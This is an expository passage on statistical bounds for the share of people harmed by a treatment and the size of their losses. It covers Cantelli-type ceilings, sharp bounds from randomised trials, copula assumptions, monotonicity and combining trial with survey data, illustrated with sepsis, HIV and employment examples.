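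Statisticians know the first result as Cantelli's inequality, although *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) traces it to work that Chebyshev published in 1874. The second comes from inventory management. As *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) explains, Scarf asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. To answer this, he needed an upper bound on the expected amount by which demand would exceed the stock, and the same mathematics applies to the expected amount by which D falls below zero.

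The table below gives the ceilings for Δ = 1. The last column is the harm rate in the population with the largest possible harm value.

| s | Ceiling on the harm rate | Ceiling on the harm value | Harm rate when the harm value is at its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2.05 | 0.40 |

These ceilings can be well above the figures for a normal distribution. The spread must be below about 0.23 times the average effect to guarantee a harm rate of at most 5% for every possible distribution. If D is normal, the spread can be up to about 0.61 times the average effect.

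The same action cannot have both the maximum harm rate and the maximum harm value. The harm value is highest when each person either gains or loses exactly √(s² + Δ²). With s = 2 and Δ = 1, 28% of people lose about 2.24 and the other 72% gain as much.

The harm rate approaches its ceiling when every loss is tiny and all the gains are equal. In the example where 99 people in a hundred are unaffected, if each of those 99 lost a thousandth of a unit instead, the harm rate would rise from zero to 99%, while the harm value would rise only from zero to about 0.001. The mean and the spread would hardly change. The harm rate can get arbitrarily close to its ceiling but can't reach it, because the losses would then have to be zero, and ties do not count as harm.

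Another inequality from Li and Prokhorov connects the two measures. In the notation used here, it becomes

HQ ≤ s√(HR(1 − HR)) − Δ · HR

With Δ = 1 and s = 2, an action that harms 5% of people can have a harm value of at most 0.39. This limit rises to 0.62 when the action harms 28% of people, then falls to 0.02 when it harms 79%. When so many people lose, their losses must be small, because the few who gain have to make up for them, and larger gains would push the spread above 2.

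### How much of the spread can a doctor act on?

So far, s has measured the variation among people in the same state. People in different states also differ in their average effects. The law of total variance splits the variance of D across the whole population into these two parts:

Var(D) = Var(Δ(X)) + E[s(X)²]

The first term on the right is the variance of the average effect across states. The second is the mean variance within states. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) calls the first kind of variation systematic and the second idiosyncratic. The state explains the systematic variation, so a doctor can act on it by choosing a' in states where a is worse on average. She cannot act on the idiosyncratic variation without more information, because patients within a state look the same to her.

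The four people in the earlier table illustrate the difference. Their values of D were 5, 4, −3 and −2, which have a variance of 12.5. Suppose the doctor uses a blood test to sort them into two groups and gives each group the action that is better for it on average. The harm rate is again relative to giving everybody a'.

| Groups that the test distinguishes | Explained variance | Unexplained variance | Harm rate after the choice |
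|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 12.5 | 1/2 |
| Persons 1 and 3 from persons 2 and 4 | 0 | 12.5 | 1/2 |
| Person 4 from the other three | 3 | 9.5 | 1/4 |
| Persons 1 and 2 from persons 3 and 4 | 12.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A test that separates persons 1 and 3 from persons 2 and 4 is useless for this decision, because action a is better by one year on average in both groups. The last test in the table explains 98% of the variance, and the doctor can use it to avoid all the harm.

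Explaining a lot of the variance does not always help, however, because it changes the choice only if the average effect is positive in some states and negative in others. Suppose a test sorted patients into two equal groups whose average gains from action a were one year and nine years. It would explain a variance of 16, but the doctor would still give a to both groups, and any patient who loses from a would still lose.

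Information that predicts how patients will fare may also fail to predict which treatment is better for them. A patient's age may predict well how long she will live under either treatment, but not how much longer she would live under one than the other. Kallus observes that many variables often help to predict outcomes, but few change the effect of the treatment.

Kallus illustrates the value of a detailed state with a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people, previously analysed by Behaghel and colleagues. He considers a hypothetical switch from counselling by private agencies to a similar programme run by a public agency. He estimates that the switch would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). A policymaker who looked only at the average might well accept the switch, especially if it saved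 money.

Kallus then used a long list of background facts, including education, work experience, region and the reason for unemployment. He found, at 90% confidence, a group making up 56% of the population for whom the average effect was negative. When he used only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region, he found no significant risk. Both analyses used the same people and outcomes, but the shorter list explained less of the variation.

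Some people in the 56% group may gain from the switch even though its average effect on the group is negative, so we can't conclude that it would harm 56% of people. Each person is either in work or not, so if the average effect across the whole population is positive, more people must gain than lose, and the harm rate must be below one half.

An agency that knew which people belonged to this group could keep them in the private programme. But Kallus notes that choosing each person's treatment using every available variable is generally infeasible for operational, ethical or reputational reasons. For example, an employment service may be unwilling to assign people to programmes by national origin, even if doing so would prevent some predictable losses.

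Even a decision based on all the available information would leave the variation within each state. A new test might explain some of this variation, but no test done beforehand could explain the part that comes from chance after the treatment begins. No one can measure exactly how much is left to explain, because the unexplained part depends on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* can therefore only put bounds on the share of the variance that the state explains.

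## How much can data alone say about the harm rate?

No trial shows how the two outcomes occur together in the same people, so most trials are compatible with a range of harm rates, however many patients they enrol. The sharp bounds, which we call the floor and the ceiling, are the ends of the narrowest range that the data and assumptions allow. The bounds in this section need only the four assumptions set out earlier.

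### When the data settle the question

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Kallus proved that when outcomes are either success or failure, the harm rate is identifiable if and only if, in almost every state, at least one of the two actions gives everyone in that state the same result. The theorem also covers a switch from one rule for assigning treatments to another, where the condition applies only to states in which the rules choose different actions.

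The condition is enough to determine the harm rate. If everyone in a state would fail under a, then a harms exactly the people who would succeed under a', and a trial shows how many there are. If everyone would succeed under a, it harms nobody. But if some people succeed and others fail under each action, at least two ways of pairing the outcomes fit the data, and they give different harm rates. Hardly any real treatment meets the condition, because the state must perfectly predict the result of one of the actions.

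### The range for successes and failures

Let μ(x, a) be the share of people in state x who would succeed under action a, and let h be the harm rate in that state. Once we choose h, the totals from the trial determine every other cell of the table:

| | Succeeds under a | Fails under a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under a' | μ(x, a') − h | h | μ(x, a') |
| Fails under a' | μ(x, a) − μ(x, a') + h | 1 − μ(x, a) − h | 1 − μ(x, a') |
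| Total | μ(x, a) | 1 − μ(x, a) | 1 |

No cell can contain a negative share of people. Writing this condition down for each of the four cells gives

max(0, μ(x, a') − μ(x, a)) ≤ HR(x; a, a') ≤ min(μ(x, a'), 1 − μ(x, a))

Every h in this range produces a possible population with the right totals, so the range cannot be any narrower. The ceiling exists because an action can harm only people who would fail under it and succeed under the alternative. The floor is positive only if a has the lower success rate, because then some people must fail under a who would succeed under the alternative.

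In Kallus's website test, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the two populations described earlier have the harm rates at the ends of this range.

Data from a real trial can leave a wide and important range of possible harm rates. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* describes a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, with 1,690 patients. Within 28 days, 31% of patients died in the control group and 25% died on the drug. The success rates were therefore 69% and 75%, and the formula gives a harm rate between 0 and 25%. The drug might have saved 6% of patients and killed nobody, or saved 31% and killed 25%. The US regulator approved the drug in 2001, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after further evidence.

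*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* objects that only extreme populations reach the ends of the range. The harm rate in the sepsis trial reaches the ceiling only if no patient would have died both with and without the drug. That is hard to believe, since some patients are presumably too ill for either treatment to save. The floor is more plausible, because it requires only that the drug kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. But no amount of trial data can rule out either end without an assumption about how a patient's outcomes with and without the drug depend on each other.

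### What the state adds

We bound the harm rate for a whole population by applying the formula within each state, then averaging the floors and the ceilings separately. This range is never wider than the one we get by ignoring the state, and it is often much narrower. In each row below, the population has two equal groups, and half of all people succeed under each action.

| Success rates in group 1 (a, a') | Success rates in group 2 (a, a') | Range for the harm rate |
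|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 to 0.5 |
| 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 0 to 0.1 |
| 90%, 50% | 10%, 50% | 0.2 to 0.3 |

In the middle row, group 1 has a ceiling of 0.1 because only 10% of its members fail under a. Group 2 has the same ceiling because only 10% of its members would succeed under a'. Knowing a person's group doesn't help in choosing between the actions, since they do equally well within each group, but it lowers the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.1. Similarly, a patient's age may greatly lower the ceiling on a treatment's harm rate even if it doesn't help in choosing a treatment.

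Kallus's proof shows that, within a state, the width of the range equals the smallest of the shares of people who succeed under a, fail under a, succeed under a', and fail under a'. The range is therefore narrow if the outcome can be predicted well under either action. In the last row of the table, nobody can predict outcomes under a', but the width is still only 0.1 in each group.

The last row is also the only one with a positive floor. Group 2's success rate is 40 percentage points lower under a than under a', so a must harm at least 40% of the group, or 20% of the population. A doctor who knew about the groups would give group 2 the other treatment and avoid this loss. In general, when outcomes are successes and failures, the floor is the mean of max(0, −Δ(X)), which is exactly the improvement in the success rate from switching to a' wherever a' is better on average. The data can therefore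 prove only harm that someone could avoid by using the state to choose the action.

Kallus shows that when a doctor already gives every state the better treatment, the floor is zero, so the data can never rule out that everybody gets the right treatment. The data usually can't rule out that some people get the wrong one either, because the ceiling is zero only when the harm rate is identifiable.

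### Outcomes with more than two values

If two actions succeed equally often and the only outcomes are success and failure, the harm rate cannot exceed one half, but with many possible outcomes it can get close to 1. Suppose that 100 people would each have a different outcome from 1 to 100 under a', and that the same 100 outcomes would occur under a. A trial would show no difference between the actions. But each person might get one unit less from a than from a', except for the person with outcome 1 under a', who would get 100 under a. The harm rate would then be 99%.

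Kallus gives bounds that cover every kind of numerical outcome. They build on a result that Makarov published in 1982 about the sum of two random quantities when we know only the distribution of each. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) traces the question to Kolmogorov. For the harm rate in state x, with every probability taken among people in that state, the bounds are

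HR ≥ the largest value over y of Pr(Y(a) < y) − Pr(Y(a') < y)

HR ≤ 1 − the largest value over y of [Pr(Y(a') ≤ y) − Pr(Y(a) < y)]

"Largest value" includes a value that the expression approaches without reaching it.

The floor comes from comparing how many people fall short of some level y under each action. If more people fall short under a than under a', then at least that many more people would reach y under a' but not under a, and they are worse off under a. The ceiling comes from counting people who get at most y under a' and at least y under a, since they are not worse off under a. Their share is at least Pr(Y(a') ≤ y) − Pr(Y(a) < y), so the harm rate is at most 1 minus that difference. Every level y gives a valid floor and ceiling, and we use the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. In the example with 100 people, the ceiling is 99%, which is the harm rate of the pairing described.

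If outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0.5 under a and 0 under a', fewer people fall below any given level under a, so the floor on the harm rate is zero. The gap between the shares below a given level is widest at y = 0.25, halfway between the means, where 59.9% fall below under a' and 40.1% under a. That gap is 19.7 percentage points, so the ceiling is 1 − 0.197, or about 0.80.

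The previous section found a harm rate of at most 40% for the same two distributions. That figure assumed that D is also normally distributed, which does not follow from the normality of each outcome. The harm rate is 80% if the worst-off 19.7% of people under a' become the best-off 19.7% under a, and everyone else drops by 19.7 percentage points in the ranking. At any given rank, the outcome under a is 0.5 higher than under a', but the drop in rank lowers each of these people's outcomes by at least that much.

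Recording outcomes in more detail can also raise the lower bound on the harm rate. In *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud describe a hypothetical trial of strong antibiotics for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. With treatment, half are cured, with some side effects. The other half don't keep to the long course of drugs and develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than the latent form but better than death.

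The treatment gives one half of the patients the resistant form. At most one sixth of all patients could have escaped death by developing it, so at least one third would have been better off untreated. The treatment cures the other half, so at most one half would have been better off untreated. The harm rate therefore lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

Sawant and Stensrud rank six possible outcomes and number them from 1 to 6. On that scale the average is 3.5 with or without the antibiotics. If we raise the value of a cure with side effects from 5 to 5.5, the antibiotics become better on average, but the floor on the harm rate is still one third because the ranking hasn't changed. So when there are more than two possible outcomes, a trial can prove that an action harms at least a third of the people in a state where it is better on average. This can't happen when the only outcomes are success and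 failure, because the floor is then zero in every state where action a is better on average.

Sawant and Stensrud nevertheless say that results on non-binary outcomes tend to be uninformative without strong assumptions that no experiment could test. The example with two normal distributions supports this, since a range from 0 to 0.80 excludes very little.

### Why the harm value has different extremes

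The harm value has its own floor and ceiling, and they come from different pairings. To find them, we can turn the harm value into a collection of success-or-failure problems. Choose a level t, and call an outcome above t a success. Someone who gets 2 from a and would have got 5 from a' is harmed in this sense for every t from 2 up to 5, a stretch of length 3, which is exactly that person's loss. Adding up the harm rates for all possible levels therefore gives the harm value:

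HQ = ∫ Pr(Y(a) ≤ t < Y(a')) dt

Let F(t) be the share of people in the state who get at most t from a, and F'(t) the share who get at most t from a'. The success rates at level t are 1 − F(t) and 1 − F'(t). Putting them into the earlier formula for successes and failures gives

∫ max(0, F(t) − F'(t)) dt ≤ HQ ≤ ∫ min(F(t), 1 − F'(t)) dt

These bounds are tight because, for each bound, a single pairing of the outcomes under a and a' gives the extreme at every level. This follows from a general result on joint distributions in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026). The floor occurs when people's outcomes are in the same order under both actions, and the ceiling occurs when the orders are opposite. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) derives the same floor given the state, but with the two actions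 exchanged, so its result applies to the benefit value.

The result can also be understood through convexity. A person's loss, max(0, −D), is a convex function of D, so its graph never bends downwards. The mean of a convex function tends to rise as D becomes more spread out around the same average. The convex order makes "more spread out" precise. *Dependence bounds for the difference of stop-loss payoffs* (2025) defines one quantity as larger than another in this order if both have the same mean and the first has at least as large an expected excess over every level. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) cites a theorem from Rüschendorf that the difference between two outcomes is smallest in the convex order when they rank people identically.

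The harm rate does not work this way, because it ignores the size of each loss. To make it as large as possible, we need many small losses and a few large gains, which is not what opposite rankings produce. The difference is clear in the example with two normal distributions:

| How the outcomes pair up | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rankings | 0 | 0 |
| Independent outcomes | 0.36 | 0.35 |
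| Opposite rankings | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The worst-off fifth become the best-off and everyone else slips | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The harm value lies between 0 and about 0.57, and the harm rate lies between 0 and about 0.80. No population has both maximums, so reporting them together as the worst case would be a mistake. The pairing that harms 80% of people has a harm value of only 0.15, about a quarter of the largest possible.

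A good description of the state can narrow the range for the harm value much more than the range for the harm rate. Suppose the state explains three quarters of the variance of each outcome, the outcomes are still normal within each state, and a is better by 0.5 on average in every state. The ceiling on the harm rate falls only from 0.80 to 0.62, while the ceiling on the harm value falls from 0.57 to 0.20. Better prediction limits the size of people's losses more than it limits the number of people with small losses.

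### Estimating the bounds

So far we have assumed that the success rates are known exactly. In practice investigators estimate them, and the obvious estimates make the range look narrower than it is. Suppose half of people succeed under each action in every state, and the trial has 100 patients per arm in each state. The true range is 0 to 0.5. By chance, a will look better in some states and worse in others. The floor counts only the states in which a looks worse, so the chance differences don't cancel out. The estimated range will be about 0.03 to 0.47 on average, and the investigators will seem to have proved that a harms at least 3% of people.

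Kallus designed an estimator to avoid this. It splits the people into groups, called folds. For each fold, an algorithm uses the data on everybody else to predict in which states a is worse on average. The estimator then uses the data on the people in the fold to estimate the average effect in those states. The floor is the estimated loss in those states multiplied by the share of people in them. For the ceiling, the algorithm predicts which of the two limits, μ(x, a') or 1 − μ(x, a), is lower in each state, and the estimator averages that limit over the people in the fold.

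In large samples, poor predictions make the range too wide, but it still contains the true harm rate. The floor is too low if the algorithm includes a state in which a is better, because the gains there offset some of the losses, or if it leaves out a state in which a is worse, because it then misses some losses. Choosing the wrong limit for the ceiling makes the ceiling too high. The guarantee that the range contains the harm rate requires a good estimate either of each person's chance of receiving each action or of the outcomes. In a randomised trial, those chances are known because the investigators set them.

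Kallus tested the method on an artificial population with seven background variables. As he made these variables more predictive, the true range of possible harm rates narrowed from 0–0.5 to the single value 0.25. He didn't specify how the two potential outcomes occurred together, so the estimates could be checked only against this range, not against a true harm rate.

Kallus also returned to the French experiment on help for unemployed people, this time to bound the harm rate itself. The experiment also included a group on standard benefits, so he could consider three changes: from standard benefits to private counselling, from standard benefits to public counselling, and from private to public counselling. Without background information, the floor was zero for all three. With it, all three floors and the lower ends of their confidence intervals were positive.

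The last of these changes is the most striking because its floor is above zero even though its estimated average effect on employment is slightly positive. Some people who would have found work under the private programme would therefore be out of work under the public one. Kallus showed this without assuming anything about how the two outcomes depend on each other. He acknowledged that the background variables were somewhat uninformative and that the method cannot identify the people who are harmed. He suggested looking first at the groups for whom the average effect is negative. The floor describes only the people in the study, who may differ from those a new policy would affect.

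Liang and Wu proved that sorting people into four groups is enough to obtain the sharp bounds, however detailed the state. A person's group depends on whether a is better than a' on average in their state and whether the two success rates in that state add up to more than 1. The first condition determines whether the state contributes to the floor, and the second determines which of the two limits gives the ceiling. Because both conditions have the same answer for everyone in a group, averaging the success rates over the group before applying the formula gives the same result as applying it state by state.

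Nobody knows the correct groups beforehand, so Liang and Wu predict them with machine learning on one part of the data and count successes and failures in the other. If the predictions are wrong, the groups still give a valid range, but a wider one. Using a few large groups keeps the counts fairly precise, which limits the false narrowing described above but doesn't remove it. Their theory shows that the estimated range is still, on average, no wider than the true range for those groups.

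In simulated trials with 500 people, Liang and Wu compared their method with a direct method that puts machine-learning predictions straight into the formulas. Both used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In one case, the treatment harmed 0.1% of people. The direct method gave an average range of 0.8% to 15.2% and included the true rate in only 0.5% of the trials, while their method gave an average range of 0.1% to 5.3% and included it in 76.5%. In another case, the treatment harmed 19.7% of people. Their method gave a much narrower range than the direct method, 16.7% to 20.4%, but missed the true rate in about half of the trials. An estimated range therefore needs a margin for sampling error. Liang and Wu's margin is cautious, since intervals extended by it at a nominal confidence level of 75% included the true rate about 98% of the time.

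Calculating such margins is harder than usual because the formulas contain "max" and "min", which switch abruptly from one quantity to another. The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the original data and records how much the estimate varies. Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, warned that this can fail for the Makarov-type bounds and drew smaller samples instead.

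*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* estimates the harm rate for an assumed correlation between the two outcomes. To obtain ordinary confidence intervals, it also assumes that few people are in states close to the switching point. This assumption can fail if a treatment makes no difference to a large group. In one set of simulations with a correlation of 0.4, the 95% intervals included the correct value 92% of the time with 500 people and 95% of the time with 2,000.

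Liang and Wu applied their method to ACTG 175, a randomised trial of HIV treatments. They compared a combination of zidovudine and zalcitabine with zidovudine alone, and counted treatment as a success if a patient's number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, had increased after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Without background information, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 43.6%. With the random forest and two folds, the estimated range was 0.4% to 31.8%, and other algorithms gave upper limits between 31.7% and 35.8%.

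With sampling error included, the range became 0 to 35.3%. Liang and Wu concluded that there was no evidence that the combination harms patients, but the same figures are also compatible with harm to nearly a third of them. Sampling error adds only 3.5 percentage points to the upper limit, and a larger trial could reduce that. The other 31.8 points would remain unless investigators could better predict patients' outcomes or made an assumption about how each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related.

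## Which extra assumptions give a single figure?

In the HIV trial, the estimated harm rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 31.8%. The range is wide mostly because we don't know how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. An assumption about this relationship can reduce the range to a single figure, but that figure may be wrong if the assumption is false. So we need to know what each assumption implies about people, and whether data could show it to be false.

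### Choosing a copula

A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one by specifying how they depend on each other. Li and colleagues assume that, among people in state x,

f(y, y') = c(F(y), F'(y')) · f(y) · f'(y')

The left side is the joint density of the two potential outcomes. On the right, f(y) and f'(y') are the separate densities of Y(a) and Y(a'), F(y) is the share of people who get at most y from a, and F'(y') is the share who get at most y' from a'. A trial can recover these four functions but not the copula density, c, which depends only on a person's two ranks. If c equals 1 everywhere, the outcomes are independent. Where c is above 1, that combination of ranks is more common than under independence.

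Li and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which converts each rank into a normal score. The middle rank becomes 0, for example, and a rank above 97.5% of people becomes 1.96. A person's two scores then follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, which the analyst has to choose. The estimation has four steps:

1. Take the people who received a and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the state. Its prediction for state x is the estimated mean, r(x, a).
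2. For the same people, square the gap between each outcome and its prediction, and fit a regression that predicts the squared gap from the state. This gives the estimated variance, σ²(x, a).
3. Repeat both steps for the people who received a'.
4. Choose ρ, take the difference between the two estimated means as Δ(x), calculate s(x) from ρ and the two variances with the earlier formula, and insert both into the formulas for a normally distributed D.

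Suppose the regressions show that a is better by half a year on average, with a standard deviation of one year under each action. The results then depend on ρ:

| ρ | s | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same trial results fit every row, so no trial of a against a' can show that a value of ρ is wrong. The choice of ρ matters most at high values. Raising ρ from −1 to 0.5 lowers the harm rate by 9 percentage points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 eliminates the remaining 31.

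Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for a range of plausible values of ρ. In this example, trying every ρ from −1 to 1 covers every harm value that the data allow, because the largest possible harm value occurs when people's rankings under the two actions are opposite (ρ = −1) and the smallest when they are identical (ρ = 1).

The harm rate, by contrast, never exceeds 0.40 in the table, although it can reach 0.80 if nothing is assumed about dependence. It reaches 0.80 when the worst-off fifth become the best-off and everyone else ends up slightly worse off, a pattern no Gaussian copula can reproduce. An analyst who tried every ρ would therefore report a maximum harm rate half as large as the true one.

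Li and colleagues set ρ to 1 in their simulations. On 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, they tried 0, 0.5 and 1, but no negative values. For the treatment rule that ignores harm, they report a harm rate of 26.8% at all three values, although the harm rate depends on ρ in the formula. They presumably evaluated that rule with a single fixed ρ, so these results don't show how much its harm rate changes with ρ.

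The formulas in the last step also assume that each outcome is normally distributed within the state. Li and colleagues infer a joint normal distribution of the outcomes from the Gaussian copula alone, but this doesn't follow without that assumption. Suppose survival times follow an exponential distribution, as they do when the risk of dying stays constant over time, with a mean of two years under a and one year under a'. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so with ρ = 1 the formula uses Δ = 1 and s = 2 − 1 = 1, and gives a harm rate of 16%. But ρ = 1 means that everyone has the same rank under both actions, so everyone lives exactly twice as long with a, and the harm rate is zero.

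An analyst can avoid this error by drawing many pairs of normal scores with correlation ρ, converting each score into the outcome at the same rank, and counting the pairs in which a does worse. This requires estimates of both full distributions, not just their means and variances. The analyst can at least use trial data to reject the assumption that each outcome is normal, because both distributions can be estimated from a trial.

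### Keeping the same rank

Setting ρ to 1 assumes rank preservation, which means that within a state, each person has the same rank under both actions. The patient who would live tenth-longest after surgery would also live tenth-longest on medication. There is then only one way to pair the two lists of outcomes from a trial, from worst with worst to best with best, and this pairing determines both the harm rate and the harm value.

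An analyst can make this assumption without noticing. Li and colleagues discuss a common regression model,

Y = r(X, A) + σ(X, A)ε

where ε is a standard normal variable that stands for everything the state leaves out. The model looks flexible, because the mean and the standard deviation can vary with the state and the action in any way. But ε is the same whichever action the person receives. Someone who would be one standard deviation above the mean with a would also be one standard deviation above the mean with a', so ρ is 1. A model with a separate ε for each action would fit the data equally well, since investigators see only one outcome per person.

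Rank preservation always gives the lowest harm value that the data allow, but not always the lowest harm rate. Suppose four people's outcomes are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 10 under a, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 under a'. If everyone keeps their rank, three of the four get half a unit less from a than from a', so the harm rate is 3/4 and the harm value is 0.375. If the person who would get 4 from a' gets 0.5 from a, and each of the others moves up a rank, only one person is worse off under a. The harm rate falls to 1/4, but the harm value rises to 0.875.

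The assumption is hard to believe when two actions work in different ways. A healthy patient who is allergic to a drug would rank near the top without it and near the bottom with it.

### Assuming that nobody is harmed

Monotonicity is the assumption that a leaves nobody worse off than a' would. If outcomes are either success or failure and a has the higher success rate, rank preservation implies monotonicity.

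Assuming monotonicity sets the harm rate and the harm value to zero regardless of the data, so it provides no information about harm. It does help to work out how many people benefit. If a drug raises survival by 28 percentage points and kills nobody, it must save exactly 28% of patients. Monotonicity may be reasonable when nobody can think of a way for action a to do damage, but then there is little reason to ask about harm.

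When the only outcomes are success and failure, a trial can refute monotonicity only by finding a state in which a is worse on average, because the lower bound on the harm rate is zero in every other state. With more than two possible outcomes, a trial can also refute monotonicity where a is better on average, if more people fall below some outcome level under a than under a'. In the rank-preservation example, a is better on average, but one of the four people gets less than 1 from a and nobody gets less than 1 from a', so a must harm someone.

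A weaker assumption is that a lowers nobody's chance of success, although bad luck may still make a particular person worse off. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, under the name s-monotonicity. Suppose that independent chances determine a person's outcome under each action. If the chance of success is q with a' and q + δ with a, the probability of harm is q(1 − q − δ). This product is at most (1 − δ)²/4, which is no more than (1 − δ)/4. Averaging over everyone gives

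HR ≤ (1 − Δ)/4

For the drug that raises survival by 28 percentage points, the harm rate is at most 18%. This bound leaves a range of possible harm rates, but it doesn't rely on an assumption that fixes the rate in advance.

### Ruling out a negative correlation

When outcomes are successes and failures, coded as 1 and 0, we don't need a copula. The ordinary correlation between the two outcomes, again written ρ, determines the harm rate exactly. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* gives the relationship, where μ and μ' stand for the success rates under a and a' in the state:

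HR = μ'(1 − μ) − ρ√(μ(1 − μ)μ'(1 − μ'))

For the sepsis drug, with survival rates of 75% on the drug and 69% without it, the harm rate is about 0.17 − 0.20ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without the drug. If the outcomes are independent, 17% of all patients would die on the drug but live without it. The harm rate falls to 7% at a correlation of 0.5 and reaches zero only at 0.86.

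Shen and colleagues obtained a single figure by assuming that a person's outcomes under the two treatments are independent within each state. This requires the state to contain everything that makes the same person do well, or badly, under both treatments, which it rarely does. For example, a patient's general health affects survival with and without a drug, and hospitals never record all of it.

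For this reason, *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* suggests assuming only that the correlation is not negative. The harm rate can then be at most μ'(1 − μ), which lowers the ceiling for the sepsis drug from 25% to 17%. The floor stays at zero unless we can also set an upper limit on the correlation. If we were confident that the correlation was below 0.86, we would have to conclude that the drug killed some patients who would otherwise have lived. The smaller the difference between two treatments, the closer the correlation must be to 1 for nobody to be harmed.

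A trial cannot test the sign of the correlation, so the assumption that it is not negative has to be justified by knowledge of the disease. The assumption is most convincing when a' is no treatment, because frail patients tend to do badly either way. It would be wrong for two antibiotics that kill different strains of a bacterium. The correlation would then be negative, because patients with one strain would recover only with a and patients with the other only with a'.

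The same paper applies the assumption to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery within 24 hours of entering intensive care. After adjustment for background information, the procedure lowered survival at 30 days by an estimated 5.5 percentage points. Without an assumption about dependence, the estimated share of patients it would kill is between 7.4% and 29.0%. Ruling out a negative correlation lowers the upper bound to 20.7%. Both ranges also rely on there being no unmeasured reason why doctors chose the catheter for patients more likely to die.

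With more than two possible outcomes, the correlation no longer determines the harm rate. In the example with two normal distributions, independent outcomes give a harm rate of 36%. The pairing with an 80% harm rate also has a correlation close to zero, so ruling out negative correlations would hardly lower the maximum possible harm rate.

### Adding people's own choices to a trial

When people choose their own treatment, those who choose a may differ in unmeasured ways from those who choose a'. These differences can help to narrow the range for the harm rate, although they are also why a survey of such people usually counts as weaker evidence than a trial. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) demonstrates the narrowing with an invented drug for a deadly disease, using bounds that Tian and Pearl derived in 2000.

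| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: choose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survive, among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survey: survive, among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

The trial results are almost identical for men and women. On their own, they allow a harm rate between 0 and 21% for either sex.

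Of every 100 men in the survey, 70 choose the drug, of whom 49 survive, and 30 avoid it, of whom 21 survive. According to the trial, 21 of the 100 would survive if nobody took the drug. The men who avoid it already account for all 21, so none of the 70 who choose it would have survived without it. The trial also shows that 49 of the 100 would survive if everybody took the drug. The men who choose it account for all 49, so none of the 30 who avoid it would have survived with it. The drug would therefore have killed the 21 of those 30 who survive without it. This raises the floor on the harm rate from 0 to 21%, which is also the ceiling, so the harm rate is 21%.

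Among 100 women, 18.9 choose the drug and survive, and 21 avoid it and survive. As before, those 21 are all the women who would survive if nobody took the drug, so it killed none of the women who took it. If everybody took it, 48.9 would survive. Since 18.9 of these are women who choose it, the other 30 must be all of the women who avoid it. So the drug would not have killed any of them either, and the harm rate is zero.

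This argument treats a person's own choice as part of the state. We get Tian and Pearl's bounds by dividing people by whether they would choose a or a', then applying the earlier formula for successes and failures to each group. The example gives single figures because in each group one of the two actions gives everybody the same result, which is Kallus's condition for identifiability.

If P is the share of people who succeed when they choose for themselves, Tian and Pearl's floor becomes

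HR ≥ max(0, P − μ) + max(0, μ' − P)

For men, P is 70% and μ is 49%, which gives the 21%. If people chose by tossing a coin, P would lie between the two success rates from the trial, and the survey would add no information.

The survey can also be used to test monotonicity. If a harms nobody, P cannot be above μ or below μ'. The men's data fail this test because P is 70% and μ is 49%. They also violate the weaker condition that the drug lowers nobody's chance of survival. The women's data pass, with a P of 39.9%. Passing does not usually prove that nobody is harmed, and it does here only because the ceiling for women is also zero.

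All of this requires the trial and the survey to cover the same population, and each person to have the same outcome from a treatment in both settings. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on such an assumption. Taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that affect how patients respond, and trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. Suppose a drug made no difference to anybody, but 49% of patients survived in the trial and 70% in the survey because the trial's patients were sicker. The formula would still give a floor of 21%.

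Some combinations of data would reveal the problem. The share of people who choose the drug and survive cannot exceed the share who would survive if everybody took it. For the men, both shares are exactly 49%. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived instead of 70%, the share who chose it and survived would be 49.7%, and the trial and the survey would be inconsistent.

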